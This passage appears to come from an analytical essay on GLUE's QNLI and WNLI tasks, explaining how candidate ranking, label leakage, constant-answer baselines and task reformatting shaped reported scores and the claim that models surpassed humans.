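Since d/√2 is about 1.41 times d/2, the ranker is more accurate than the classifier whenever the system has any skill. The classifier bases each decision on one noisy score, while the ranker uses two that bear on the same choice. If d is 0, both are right half the time, so ranking doesn't help a system that has no skill.

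BERT-large's accuracy of 90.5% on the first release implies that d/2 is 1.31, so d is about 2.62. Dividing d by √2 gives 1.85, so the predicted accuracy with ranking is Φ(1.85), or 96.8%. The measured accuracy was 96.1%. The change of format could therefore account for the whole gain, even if the model got no better at telling whether a sentence answers a question.

The calculation is only an illustration, since none of these papers reports how the scores are distributed. It assumes that the scores are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, that each question has exactly one positive and one negative sentence, and that training with the ranking loss leaves d unchanged. Independence is probably the most doubtful assumption. If an oddly worded question lowers the scores of both its sentences, the ranker should do better than the formula predicts, because the shared reduction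 cancels out when the two scores are compared. The ranker should do worse if a high score for one sentence tends to go with a low score for the other, for instance because the positive sentence looks unlike the question and the negative one looks like it.

### Finding rivals in the training data

The second release of QNLI prevented ranking only briefly. On 25 February 2019, MT-DNN scored 93.1% on its test set and BERT-large 92.7%. By 1 April, a new version of MT-DNN had reached 96.0%. Liu, He and colleagues (2019) had trained it partly on the averaged predictions of three other models, a technique known as distillation. *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding* credits distillation for the new version's gains over the old one, but on QNLI's development data, distillation raised accuracy only from 92.9% to 93.2%.

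The caption under their results gives a more likely reason for the rest. For QNLI, they trained a ranker on the first release and a classifier on the second, then merged the two sets of test predictions without explaining how. If the second release redistributed the same pairs, some of its test rows may also appear, with their labels, in the first release's training file. They don't say whether they checked for this.

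Two stronger models followed that summer. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) pretrained XLNet to predict words in many different orders. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's design for RoBERTa but trained it for longer on about ten times as much text. Both teams ranked sentences for their test submissions but reported development results from an ordinary classifier so that readers could compare them with BERT.

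Liu, Ott and colleagues describe the method most clearly. A system takes candidate sentences from the training set, compares them with one another, and classifies a single pair of question and sentence as positive. They write that this "significantly simplifies the task" and that the results are not directly comparable with BERT's, but they adopted it because other recent submissions had. The appendix to *XLNet* describes the method in one sentence that refers back to MT-DNN.

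Neither team explains how to find the candidates. The simplest way would be to look up each test question in the training file and take the sentences paired with it there. But if every question has exactly one positive and one negative pair, the test label must be the opposite of the public training label, and a program could fill it in without reading either sentence. Neither team reports doing this, and Liu, Ott and colleagues describe a model comparing the sentences. Still, a ranker that takes its candidates from labelled data could draw on answers that a classifier would not have, and the published descriptions are too short to rule out that this affected the scores.

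RoBERTa scored 94.7% on the development data as a classifier and 98.9% on the test data with ranking, which is about 290 errors compared with about 60. The two results also differ in other ways. The 94.7% is the median of five runs of a single model. The 98.9% comes from an ensemble, which combines the predictions of five to seven models, and the team tried a slightly wider range of training settings for it. The development and test pairs are different examples.

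Other models' results give some idea of how much these differences matter. An ensemble of MT-DNN models scored 93.5% on QNLI's development data, 0.6 points more than a single model. BERT-large scored 0.3 points higher on the test data than on the development data. If RoBERTa gained about as much from ensembling and from the change to test data, those two differences explain roughly one point of the 4.2, and most of the remaining three probably come from ranking.

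The simple model from the last section predicts a similar gain. The table below shows the ranking accuracy the model predicts from each system's accuracy as a classifier.

| System | Classifier, development data | Predicted with ranking | Reported with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, first release | 90.5 | 96.8 | 96.1, development data |
| MT-DNN with distillation | 93.2 | 98.3 | 96.0, test data, merged with a classifier |
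| RoBERTa | 94.7 | 98.9 | 98.9, test data, ensemble |
| XLNet | 94.9 | 99.0 | 99.0, test data, ensemble |

The exact matches for RoBERTa and XLNet are partly luck, since the predictions don't account for ensembles, which should have raised the reported scores a little. MT-DNN scored well below its prediction, possibly because its team merged the ranker with a classifier or trained the ranker on the old data. But the table does show that a score can rise from about 95% to 99% without any improvement in reading ability.

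Ranking also affected the overall GLUE standings, because three extra points on QNLI add a third of a point to a system's average over the nine tasks. When RoBERTa took the lead in July 2019, it scored 88.5 to XLNet's 88.4. A team that followed the task description and classified each pair separately would have scored below both, even with an equally good model.

Ranking suits some applications, such as search engines, which usually have several passages to choose from and need the best one. But ranking brings back SQuAD's assumption that one of the candidates must contain the answer. A QNLI score from ranking is therefore a poor measure of whether a system can recognise that a sentence does not answer a question.

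### What "above human" meant

In the test results from Liu, He and colleagues, MT-DNN scored 93.1% on QNLI, compared with 91.2% for people. Nangia and Bowman (2019) reported the human figure in *Human vs. Muppet*, where they call MT-DNN "BigBird".

Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers and used the same procedure for all nine GLUE tasks. Workers first read short instructions and labelled 20 examples from the development data, and they could click a button to see the correct answers. Anyone who got fewer than 65% right could not continue. The researchers set this bar low because the platform could not stop people from changing their answers after seeing the correct ones. For each task except the much smaller WNLI, the researchers then drew 500 test examples at random, had five workers label each one, and took the majority vote.

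People averaged 87.1 over the nine tasks and BERT-large averaged 80.5, with by far the widest gap on WNLI. QNLI was one of three tasks where BERT scored higher, with 92.7% against 91.2%, but the two figures come from different test sets. Nangia and Bowman collected their labels before GLUE replaced the first release of QNLI, while BERT's 92.7% is on the second. They mention in a footnote that BERT-large gained 1.6 points when the release changed, so it must have scored about 91.1% on the test set that people saw, roughly the same as the human score.

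Even without that correction, the gap was too small to mean much. With 500 examples, chance alone can move a score near 91% by about 2.5 points in either direction. Human scores also depend on who takes the test. On CoLA, GLUE's grammar task, an earlier study that used linguistics PhD students got 71.3, while Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers got 66.4. *SuperGLUE* (2019), which describes GLUE's successor, was stricter and kept only workers who had scored at or above the median in training. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that human baselines like these are unreliable, and notes that some of SuperGLUE's come from only 100 test examples.

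Nangia and Bowman call their estimate of human performance conservative. To gauge how much unclear instructions had held people back, they looked only at the examples on which all five workers agreed. On those, people matched 95.1% of the QNLI labels and BERT-large matched 93.6%. This comparison favours people somewhat, since human agreement decided which examples to keep. In the other 4.9%, all five people chose the opposite of the label. Some of these may be shared mistakes, but others are probably labels that the conversion got wrong. A system that matches 99% of the labels agrees with the conversion program more often than five unanimous readers do, but this doesn't show that it understands the sentences better.

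People also had far less practice, with 20 examples to BERT's more than 100,000. When Nangia and Bowman limited BERT-large to 5,000 training examples, its accuracy on QNLI fell to 89.2%. With 500 it fell to 85.7%, 5.5 points below the human score. Accuracy on other tasks fell much more under the same limit. On MNLI, where chance is about 33%, it dropped from 86.7% to 61.8%. Nangia and Bowman suggest that accuracy fell less on QNLI partly because its sentences come from Wikipedia, which was in BERT's pretraining data.

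The comparison between people and the ranking systems is the least fair. The workers labelled a random sample of individual pairs, so they could rarely, if ever, compare two sentences for the same question. By the formula used above for models, their 91.2% accuracy on single pairs corresponds to roughly 97.2% with ranking. RoBERTa's 98.9% is 7.7 points above the published human baseline, but only 1.7 points above this estimate for crowdworkers who had seen 20 examples.

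## How WNLI is built from Winograd schemas

The ranking systems did well on QNLI because they regrouped sentences that the conversion had separated. The conversion to WNLI also separates candidates that belong together. To solve a Winograd schema, a system chooses which of two people or things a pronoun refers to, but in WNLI it sees one candidate at a time and answers yes or no.

### From one schema to four pairs

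Wang and colleagues describe the conversion in two sentences. Written out as steps, it goes like this:

1. Take a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun as the premise.
2. Replace the pronoun with one of the candidates to make a hypothesis.
3. Do the same with each of the other candidates.
4. Label a pair "entailment" if its candidate is the right one, and "not entailment" if it isn't.

A schema has two versions with two candidates each, so it gives four sentence pairs. In one schema from the training data, one version is "Bill passed the half-empty plate to John because he was hungry" and the other ends in "full" instead of "hungry".

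| Last word of the premise | Candidate | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| hungry | John | John was hungry | entailment |
| hungry | Bill | Bill was hungry | not entailment |
| full | Bill | Bill was full | entailment |
| full | John | John was full | not entailment |

The training file on Hugging Face has three of these four pairs among its first hundred rows. Another row has the premise "Lily spoke to Donna, breaking her concentration" and the hypothesis "Lily spoke to Donna, breaking Donna's concentration", labeled "entailment". Replacing "her" with "Lily's" instead gives the pair with the opposite label. In another row, someone puts a cake away in the refrigerator and adds, "It has a lot of butter in it." The hypothesis that the cake has a lot of butter in it is also labeled "entailment". The other version of that schema has "leftovers" instead of "butter", so the first "it" refers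 to the refrigerator.

The Lily row repeats the whole premise, as the GLUE paper's description suggests. The cake row keeps only the part with the pronoun, which is much more common. Only seven of the first hundred training rows repeat the whole premise. The short form makes the premise necessary, since nobody can judge "The suitcase is too large" without knowing what was supposed to go in it.

Replacing words in this way also produced some flawed examples. One hypothesis, from a passage about cutting buttonholes, reads "Even one thread uncut will leave the right size too small". Another row pairs the premise "Emma did not pass the ball to Janie although she was open" with the hypothesis "She saw that Janie was open". It is labelled "entailment", although nobody sees anything in the premise. The hypothesis probably belongs to a neighbouring premise, in which Emma "saw that she was open".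 Errors like these would hardly matter in QNLI, but they matter more in WNLI because it is so small.

WNLI has 634 training pairs according to the GLUE paper and 635 in the Hugging Face copy. The rows in that copy are numbered 0 to 634, so Wang and colleagues may have mistaken the last row number for the total. The development set has 71 pairs and the test set has 146. The training pairs are mostly puzzles that researchers wrote, including well-known published schemas such as the trophy and the suitcase, while the test pairs come from the new examples adapted from fiction books. In the public copy, every test label is −1, which means the label is hidden. In the training and development sets, 1 means entailment and 0 means not entailment, the opposite of QNLI.

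### Two questions instead of one choice

GLUE scores every pair separately, so a system can accept both "Bill was full" and "John was full" for the same sentence, or reject both. In the original challenge, a system has to name one person. Wang and colleagues warn that there is therefore no "systematic correspondence" between a system's score on WNLI and its score on the original challenge.

The connection is loose. Suppose each sentence has two candidates and a system labels 75% of the pairs correctly. It might accept the wrong candidate and reject the right one for a quarter of the sentences, in which case it would also score 75% on the original puzzles. But it might instead make one mistake in each of half the sentences.

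A system's WNLI score doesn't determine how many of the original puzzles it would solve, because WNLI tests each candidate separately, while in the original puzzles the system has to choose between them. Suppose it gives "Bill was full" a 90% chance of being entailed and "John was full" a 60% chance. With a cut-off of 50% it accepts both and loses a point on WNLI, but if it had to choose, it would correctly choose Bill. In another sentence it might accept both and favour the wrong one. A system that gets 75% of the WNLI pairs right could therefore solve anywhere from 50% to 100% of the original puzzles. Later systems raised their scores partly by going back to comparing the candidates.

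### A constant answer scores 65.1%

The training labels are evenly split, but about 65% of the test pairs are labeled "not entailment". A system that always gives this answer scores 65.1% without identifying what any pronoun refers to, because it rejects every candidate.

A baseline of 65.1% on 146 test pairs means that 95 are not entailed and 51 are. If each pronoun has exactly one right candidate, the test has 51 pronouns with an average of about 2.9 candidates each. With two candidates each, half the pairs would be entailed. An average of 2.9 is plausible for passages from fiction, which often mention several people, though the GLUE paper doesn't give the number of candidates.

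On these assumptions, the constant answer is hard to beat. A system that picks one candidate per pronoun labels all of that pronoun's pairs correctly when it picks the right candidate. When it picks a wrong one, it mislabels two pairs, the one it wrongly accepts and the one it wrongly rejects. To beat the constant answer, it has to get more than 95 pairs right, which allows at most 50 mistakes, so it has to resolve at least 26 of the 51 pronouns correctly.

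| Strategy | Pronouns resolved | Pairs right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not entailment" | 0 of 51 | 95 | 65.1% |
| Pick a candidate at random | about 18 of 51 | about 80 | about 55% |
| Pick with some skill | 22 of 51 | 88 | 60.3% |
| Pick with enough skill to beat the constant answer | 26 of 51 | 96 | 65.8% |

So a system with some ability to resolve pronouns can score lower (60%) than a system with none (65.1%).

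The GLUE paper reports the same WNLI score, 65.1%, for all 17 systems it tested. Twelve were recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence word by word. Wang and colleagues trained six of them on each task separately and six on all nine tasks together. The other five systems were published encoders that turn a sentence into a list of numbers. None of the 17 beat giving the same answer every time, so Wang and colleagues replaced their WNLI predictions with that answer. The identical scores therefore don't measure the systems' performance, but they still add 7.2 points (65.1 divided by nine) to every overall average, the highest of which is only 70.0.

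### Worse than guessing on the development set

Only the development scores, which Wang and colleagues left unchanged, show how those systems actually performed on WNLI. Some of the networks used ELMo or CoVe, two sets of word representations that other researchers had pretrained on large amounts of text. Some used attention, which lets a network match the words of one sentence against those of the other.

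| Network | Trained on each task separately | Trained on all nine tasks together |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 56.3 | 9.9 |
| With ELMo | 56.3 | 14.1 |
| With CoVe | 54.9 | 32.4 |
| With attention | 60.6 | 9.9 |
| With attention and ELMo | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| With attention and CoVe | 57.7 | 29.6 |

A score of 9.9% is 7 right answers out of 71. Guessing by coin toss would do as badly less than once in a trillion attempts. A system that has no information about the labels gets about half of them right, so one that is wrong nine times out of ten must have picked up a good deal of information, and reversing its answers would give a score of 90.1%.

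Wang and colleagues trace this to a "data quirk". The training and development sets share some hypotheses, and a system that has memorised the training examples gives the wrong label to the matching development examples. In one training row, George gets free tickets to a play and gives them to Eric "because he was particularly eager to see it". The hypothesis that George was particularly eager to see it is labelled "not entailment". Replacing "because" with "even though" changes the label to "entailment", although the hypothesis stays the same.

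The design of the schemas causes the same problem even when no hypothesis appears twice. Suppose the pair with "Bill was hungry" were in the development set and the other three plate pairs in the training set. The training pair with the same premise, "John was hungry", and the one with the same candidate, "Bill was full", are both labeled "entailment". Only "John was full", which differs in both premise and candidate, has the correct label, "not entailment". A system that gives a new pair the label of the most similar pair it has seen will therefore get "Bill was hungry" wrong.

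This could happen with most of the development set, which has 71 of the 706 labelled pairs. If the split were random and every premise had two candidates, the other pair with the same premise would be in the training set about 90% of the time. A system that copied the label from there would be wrong on about 64 of the 71 development pairs. The two worst networks were wrong on exactly 64. Simple copying is therefore enough to produce a score this low, though the match doesn't prove that these networks copied labels.

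Most of the networks trained on each task separately seem to have learned nothing. Three of them scored exactly 56.3%, or 40 out of 71, and so did four of the five published encoders. Each of these seven probably gave the same answer to every pair.

Wang and colleagues don't explain why only the networks trained on all nine tasks fell below chance. Part of the reason is probably how they chose which version of each network to keep. For a network trained on one task, they used its development score on that task. A network that started to memorise WNLI would have lost points there, so an earlier version that had learned almost nothing would have scored higher. For the networks trained on all nine tasks, they used the average score across the tasks, so gains on other tasks could offset a collapse on WNLI. They also weighted each task's examples in inverse proportion to the task's size, which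 made each of the few WNLI examples count heavily and may have encouraged memorising.

The WNLI development set is therefore a bad guide for choosing between systems. Across the nine development sets, the basic network trained on all tasks averaged 60.0, against 66.7 for the one trained on each task separately. WNLI accounts for 5.2 points of that 6.7-point gap. On the test sets, where both used one constant answer for every WNLI example, the network trained on all tasks scored slightly higher, 64.2 to 63.9.

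Swapping the label codes would also turn a score of 90% into 10%, or the reverse. In a Spanish translation of WNLI on Hugging Face, the development labels were reversed until a correction in May 2024. With reversed labels, a system that had only memorised the training pairs could score around 90% on the development set.

Wang and colleagues call the development set *adversarial* because models that memorise the training examples do badly on it. Levesque, who devised the schemas, wanted questions that were adversarial in a different sense, in that simple tricks would not be enough to answer them. A course handout from Stanford (2020) argues that WNLI isn't adversarial in his sense and is an ordinary test whose examples resemble Winograd schemas. There is a good argument for this view of the test set, because Levesque guarded against simple rules by pairing each sentence with a twin that has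 the opposite answer, and the test set's passages come from novels, so they have no twin unless someone writes one.

### The same substitution in two other datasets

White and colleagues had made the same substitution a year before GLUE. The sentence about the bird and the pie comes from Definite Pronoun Resolution (DPR), a 2012 collection by Rahman and Ng in which each sentence has one pronoun and two candidates for what it refers to. Poliak and colleagues give another example, "People raise dogs because they are obedient", for which the correct hypothesis replaces "they" with "dogs". The converted dataset has about 3,400 pairs, roughly five times as many as WNLI's training set. Its labels are evenly split in the test data too, so always giving the same answer scores no better than chance there.

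DPR hypotheses repeat everything in the premise except the pronoun. Poliak and colleagues point out that this should help a system that sees only the hypothesis as much as any conversion could. A person who read only "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves" would suspect something was wrong with it. But when the researchers trained a network on the hypotheses alone, it scored 49.95%, the same as the majority baseline.

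They also found that, unlike in SNLI, few words in DPR appear much more often with one label than with the other, which is some evidence that single words don't reveal the labels. The network's score is weaker evidence, because the best published system that could read both sentences scored only 49.5%. A network that can't resolve pronouns when it reads the premise won't resolve them without it, whether or not the data contain subtler cues.

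Poliak and colleagues also converted the *Winogender* schemas, which Rachel Rudinger and colleagues wrote to test for gender bias, for their collection of 13 recast datasets. Changing one word in an ordinary Winograd schema changes the answer, but in a Winogender schema only the pronoun's gender changes, and the answer should stay the same. In the invented example "The plumber told the tenant that she had fixed the leak", the plumber did the fixing whether the pronoun is "she" or "he". If a system accepts "The plumber had fixed the leak" after one version and rejects it after the other, the pronoun's gender has influenced its answer.

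People wrote a short hypothesis by hand, without a template, for each correct or incorrect reading, which produced 464 pairs. That was too few for training, so Poliak and colleagues used them only to test a network trained on other data. The network got 50.65%, three more correct answers than it would have got by always giving the same answer. The researchers describe the converted schemas as a potential method for detecting gender bias, but the results are not very informative until a system can resolve most of the pronouns. A system that always answers "entailment" would treat "he" and "she" alike and so appear unbiased.

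### Does the premise entail the hypothesis?

The WNLI labels come directly from the answers to the original puzzles. Wang and colleagues do not mention having people judge the converted pairs for entailment, as annotators did for the PASCAL pairs.

Once a reader decides that "he" is Bill, "Bill was full" just repeats part of the premise, so the only difficulty is deciding who "he" is. That depends on what people usually do with plates. Bill might have passed John the half-empty plate because John was full and wanted only a small helping, so the label is right only under the loose definition of entailment.

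Unlike a choice between two candidates, however, a definition of entailment based on likelihood needs a cut-off. Suppose a reader is 60% sure that the pronoun refers to Bill. If asked to choose a candidate, the reader should say Bill. If asked only whether the sentence supports "Bill was full", the same reader could reasonably say no, because 60% isn't very sure. WNLI would mark that answer as a mistake. This should rarely happen with the published schemas, whose answers are meant to be obvious to people, but passages adapted from fiction may leave more room for doubt.

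WNLI's negative label covers both neutral pairs and contradictions, and the training set includes both. In one neutral pair, John is jogging when he sees a man juggling watermelons, and the next sentence is "He was very impressive". The hypothesis is that John was very impressive, which may also be true. In one contradiction, the trophy in the premise is too large to fit in the suitcase, and the hypothesis is "The suitcase is too large".

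Some hypotheses contain a second pronoun. To judge "Emma saw that she was open", a system has to work out that "she" is Janie, although the label concerns only who saw this.

A system that correctly applied the logical definition of entailment would reject nearly all of WNLI's hypotheses, because an ambiguous pronoun almost always has another possible reading. It would score about 65% on the test set, the same as a system that rejected every hypothesis without reading the sentences.

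## How systems moved from majority guessing to high scores on WNLI

By early 2019, pretrained models had raised the scores on most GLUE tasks, but no submission had beaten 65.1% on WNLI, the accuracy of answering "not entailment" every time. In *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues left WNLI out of their results as "problematic". They noted in an appendix that the GLUE website mentioned issues with the dataset's construction, and that every trained system so far had scored below 65.1%. In their own submission, they answered "not entailment" for every test example.

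### Broken data or a missing skill

Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers scored 95.9% on the same test. Nangia and Bowman complained that several papers had blamed poor results on the task, claiming it "must be somehow broken". They thought WNLI was hard because experts had written the schemas without cues that a simple system could exploit, and that the low scores showed a weakness in the models.

The human score is good evidence that the test labels are sound, but WNLI's 634 training pairs could still be close to useless for training a model. *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?* (2018) reports that models quickly overfitted these pairs, and that the resulting below-chance development scores made it hard to decide when to stop training.

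A score of 65.1% doesn't show that a model can't resolve pronouns. On the test pairs that all five crowdworkers labelled alike, people scored 97.5% and BERT scored 59.3%, below its score on the full test. BERT's score probably fell because it answered "not entailment" every time and a larger share of these pairs were entailments. A constant answer doesn't show whether the model could resolve pronouns in another format.

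### Filling in a blank

*A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues, 2019) reported the first score above the baseline. It used a different format, replacing the pronoun with a blank and using BERT to estimate how probable each candidate was as the missing text, which is close to what BERT does in pretraining. In "Bill passed the half-empty plate to John because ___ was hungry", the system compares the probabilities of "Bill" and "John". If a candidate has several word pieces, the sentence gets one blank for each, and the system averages their log probabilities.

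For training, they used this loss, which the training procedure tries to make as small as possible:

L = −log P(c₁ | s) + α · max(0, log P(c₂ | s) − log P(c₁ | s) + β)

Here, s is the sentence with the blank, c₁ is the right candidate, and c₂ is the wrong one. The first term rewards a high probability for the right candidate. The second is a penalty that disappears once the right candidate is far enough ahead. Kocijan and colleagues set α to 20 and β to 0.2, so the right candidate must be about 1.22 times as probable as the wrong one to avoid the penalty.

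Suppose the model gives John, the right answer, a probability of 0.3 and Bill 0.4. The first term is 1.2 and the penalty is 20 × (0.29 + 0.2), or about 9.8, so the loss is about 11. If the probabilities were swapped, the penalty would be zero and the loss 0.9. Training therefore depends mostly on which candidate has the higher probability, much like the ranking loss for QNLI.

To apply this to WNLI, Kocijan and colleagues had to turn each entailment pair back into a pronoun problem. Their program aligned the premise with the hypothesis to recover the pronoun and the candidate, and used the other nouns in the sentence as alternative candidates. The system answered "entailment" only if the candidate in the hypothesis scored highest.

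They trained on the Definite Pronoun Resolution collection, which they call WSCR, rather than on WNLI's own training pairs. WSCR has 1,322 training examples, and they removed six that also appear among the original 273 Winograd problems. They also generated examples from Wikipedia by finding sentences that contain the same noun twice, blanking out the second occurrence and offering the sentence's other nouns as wrong answers. This produced about 130 million examples, and they kept 2.4 million. They checked 200 by hand and judged 45.5% easy, 45% hard and 8.5% impossible to solve from the context. The other 1% were parsing errors.

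| Training after BERT's pretraining | Original 273 problems | WNLI test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 65.8 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 61.9 | 71.2 |
| Definite Pronoun Resolution | 71.4 | 71.9 |
| Wikipedia sentences, then Definite Pronoun Resolution | 72.5 | 74.7 |

The first row shows BERT's results with the blank format alone, before any training on pronoun resolution. BERT got only one more WNLI pair right than it would have by always giving the same answer. But it got 61.9% of the original problems right, where guessing gets about half, so it already had some ability to resolve pronouns.

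The pronoun collection has the clearest effect, adding about 26 correct answers on the original 273 problems. The Wikipedia sentences added eight correct answers on WNLI but none on the original problems. With only 146 test pairs, chance alone can move a score near 72% by about seven points in either direction, so the WNLI scores are too imprecise to show which source helped more.

Kocijan and colleagues also tested whether it helps to train on pairs of pronoun examples that differ by a word or phrase. They trained one model on half of the collection, keeping pairs together, and another on the same number of examples with one taken from each pair. The first got 70.3% of the original problems right and the second 66.3%, a difference of 11 problems. This suggests that seeing both versions of a sentence is useful, though they did not repeat the test on WNLI. They did not try the extra data in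 the entailment format, so their results can't separate the benefit of the data from that of the fill-in-the-blank format.

### From 75% to 90%

Two months later, He, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft (2019) combined filling in the blank with another way of judging candidates in *A Hybrid Neural Network Model for Commonsense Reasoning*. Their system has two parts that share one copy of BERT. One scores a candidate by its probability in the blank. The other estimates whether the candidate matches the pronoun by comparing BERT's representations of the two. The system averages the two scores. Its training loss includes a ranking term that pushes the right candidate's score above the wrong one's.

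The two parts made different mistakes. The blank-filling part easily resolved "Now I have to get it repaired" in an example about a storm that knocks a tree through a roof. He and colleagues attribute this to "the roof repaired" being the more common phrase in BERT's pretraining text. The same part failed on the example about demonstrators who advocated violence, where both candidates fit the blank about equally well, but the matching part got it right.

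He and colleagues trained only on the Definite Pronoun Resolution data and used WNLI's 705 labelled pairs to choose between versions of the system. On those pairs the full system scored 77.1%. Without the matching part it scored 74.5%, without the blank-filling part 75.1%, and without the ranking term 74.8%.

One trained system scored 74.6% as a classifier, accepting every candidate above a cut-off, and 77.1% as a ranker, accepting only the best candidate for each sentence. The simple model from the QNLI section would predict a larger jump, to about 82.5%. The gain may be smaller because candidates for the same blank compete for the same probability, so a classifier's score for one already reflects something about the others.

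On the WNLI test, a single version of the system scored 83.6%. A majority vote of the versions saved at the last six stages of training scored 89.0%, so voting alone added eight correct answers.

Liu, Ott and colleagues reached the same 89.0% with RoBERTa. They found WNLI's entailment format "challenging to work with" and switched to SuperGLUE's version of the data, which marks the pronoun and one candidate in the sentence. They trained with Kocijan and colleagues' loss and used spaCy, a standard language-processing program, to find other noun phrases that could serve as wrong candidates. The loss needs a known right answer, so they could train only on the positive examples and discarded more than half of the data. They did not use an additional pronoun dataset, but 31 GB of RoBERTa's 160 GB of pretraining text came from web pages that other researchers had chosen because they resembled the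 story-like style of Winograd schemas.

The XLNet team describes its method for WNLI in one sentence of the paper's appendix, where it reports using the same loss. The XLNet ensemble scored 90.4% by July 2019, and the later version of the paper reports 92.5% in October.

| System | WNLI test | Pairs right, out of 146 | How it produced the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant "not entailment" | 65.1 | 95 | no reading |
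| Kocijan and colleagues | 74.7 | 109 | one model |
| He and colleagues | 83.6 | 122 | one model |
| He and colleagues | 89.0 | 130 | vote of six saved versions |
| RoBERTa | 89.0 | 130 | ensemble |
| XLNet, July 2019 | 90.4 | 132 | ensemble |
| XLNet, October 2019 | 92.5 | 135 | ensemble |

All of these systems compared candidates instead of using the entailment format. They differ in almost everything else, including the pretrained model, the additional data and the number of models in the ensemble, so the table can't show how much each change contributed.

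Higher WNLI scores also determined when models passed the human average on GLUE. If they had given the same answer to every WNLI pair, XLNet would have averaged about 85.6 in July 2019 and RoBERTa about 85.8, both below the human average of 87.1. The 2019 headline that models had overtaken people on GLUE therefore depended on a task with 146 test pairs, and on systems abandoning the entailment format that GLUE had given it.

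### What SuperGLUE changed

Several of GLUE's creators had already started on a replacement. *SuperGLUE* kept the two GLUE tasks its designers considered hardest, RTE and the Winograd schemas, and dropped the other seven, including QNLI. The designers chose tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve but the best systems could not. *SuperGLUE* doesn't discuss QNLI individually, but by then models had matched or passed the human score on it.

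SuperGLUE replaced WNLI's entailment pairs with a single sentence in which a pronoun and a noun are marked, and the system decides whether the pronoun refers to that noun. Its training, development and test sets have no sentences in common, which removed the overlap that had made WNLI's development set misleading. They contain 554, 104 and 146 examples respectively. A system that always gives the more common answer still scores 65.1% on the test set.

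Even in the new format, BERT scored 64.3%, one pair fewer than always giving the same answer would get right. People got all 146 pairs right by majority vote, whereas Nangia and Bowman's workers had missed about six in the entailment format. The two studies used different workers and screening, but the marked version may also be easier for people to understand.

The SuperGLUE team credited the recent progress on WNLI to a "heuristic data augmentation scheme". That doesn't easily explain RoBERTa's score, because RoBERTa needed no additional pronoun examples for fine-tuning. SuperGLUE's new rules prohibited systems from sharing information between test examples, so a system could not regroup the rows about one sentence and choose the best. But it could still find rival candidates within the sentence itself, as RoBERTa's did.

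### How much came from the format

In *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of the set-up while keeping the pretrained model fixed. They trained RoBERTa on SuperGLUE's Winograd task in six ways, running each one 60 times with different random seeds and training settings. The test scores below are for ensembles of the five best runs.

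| What the system read and how it decided | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sentence with a blank, candidates compared | 86 |
| Sentence with the candidate filled in, candidates compared in training and testing | 77 |
| The same, but with a separate training loss for each candidate | 77 |
| Sentence with the candidate filled in, trained on one at a time, compared only in testing | 86 |
| Sentence with the candidate filled in, always judged alone | 67 |
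| Sentence with pronoun and candidate marked, judged alone | 80 |

The set-up that scored 67% is the closest to WNLI, since the system sees a completed sentence and answers yes or no. In this set-up, RoBERTa, which scored 89% on the leaderboard, got only three more pairs right than a system that always gives the same answer. The set-up in the row above uses the same training loss and differs only in accepting the best candidate instead of any candidate above 50%. This raised the test score from 67% to 86%.

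The size of that gain is uncertain. The paper's text gives it as 6 points, which doesn't match the test scores it lists, and the abstract gives a range of 2 to 6 points over two datasets. Liu, Huang and colleagues put more weight on the spread of development scores, because the test is so small. Some set-ups scored anywhere from guessing level to near the best published result, depending on the seed and settings. Scores with the blank were much steadier, with a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, compared with 7 when the system compared completed sentences. On WinoGrande, a larger collection of similar puzzles, comparing candidates only at test time did not help.

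Having models compare candidates to fill the blank, instead of judging each marked span alone, raised development accuracy by 21.1 points for RoBERTa and 10.5 for BERT. Liu, Huang and colleagues conclude that extracting rival candidates brings "dramatic gains without significantly changing the reasoning ability" of a model. They recommend that benchmark designers either give everyone the candidates or forbid their use.

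But the format can't explain the whole rise, so better pretraining must account for part of it. RoBERTa also beat BERT when both used the blank, and its 80% with marked spans is far above the 64.3% that SuperGLUE reports for BERT with a similar method. None of these experiments removed the story-like web pages from RoBERTa's pretraining, so it is unknown how much those pages contributed.

T5, a much larger model from Google, is further evidence that a system doesn't need a list of candidates. It reads the sentence with the pronoun marked and writes out the noun phrase the pronoun refers to. Liu, Huang and colleagues report that it scored 94% on the 146 test examples, or about 137 right. With so few examples, one or two of them can make two systems' scores differ by a point or more.

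Researchers who kept to ordinary fine-tuning continued to omit WNLI. *Mask More and Mask Later* (2022) excludes it because the standard approach could not beat the majority baseline, and *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (2023) excludes both WNLI and SuperGLUE's version because beating that baseline requires "a complete reformulation" of the tasks. A GLUE average without WNLI covers eight tasks, so it can't be compared directly with the leaderboard's nine-task average.

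## Whether high Winograd scores show common sense

The systems that did well on WNLI chose between possible referents for a pronoun, a task that Levesque and colleagues thought would require background knowledge about the world. But a system might also choose correctly because the sentences contain other clues, or because they were in its training data.

### Word associations and swapped names

Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, looked for such clues in the 273 original problems. They showed three people the two candidates and only the clause with the pronoun, such as "get it repaired" with a tree and a roof, and asked whether one candidate was strongly associated with the clause and the other not at all. All three said yes for 37 problems, or 13.5%. Levesque and colleagues had meant to exclude such problems but had no strict procedure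 for doing so.

Language models did much better on the 37 associative problems than on the other 236. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word, got 34 of the 37 right (91.9%) but only 65.7% of the others. Still, the 37 problems can't account for a very high score, because a system that solved all of them by association and guessed at the rest would get about 155 of the 273 right, or 57%.

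Trichelair and colleagues also swapped the two candidates in the 131 problems where three native speakers agreed that the sentence still worked. In one example, Emma did not pass the ball to Janie although she saw that Janie was open. Janie has the ball in the swapped version, so the right answer changes from Emma to Janie. A system that simply favors one name will give the same answer both times. The researchers reported accuracy before and after the swap, and a *consistency* score, which is the share of answers that changed.

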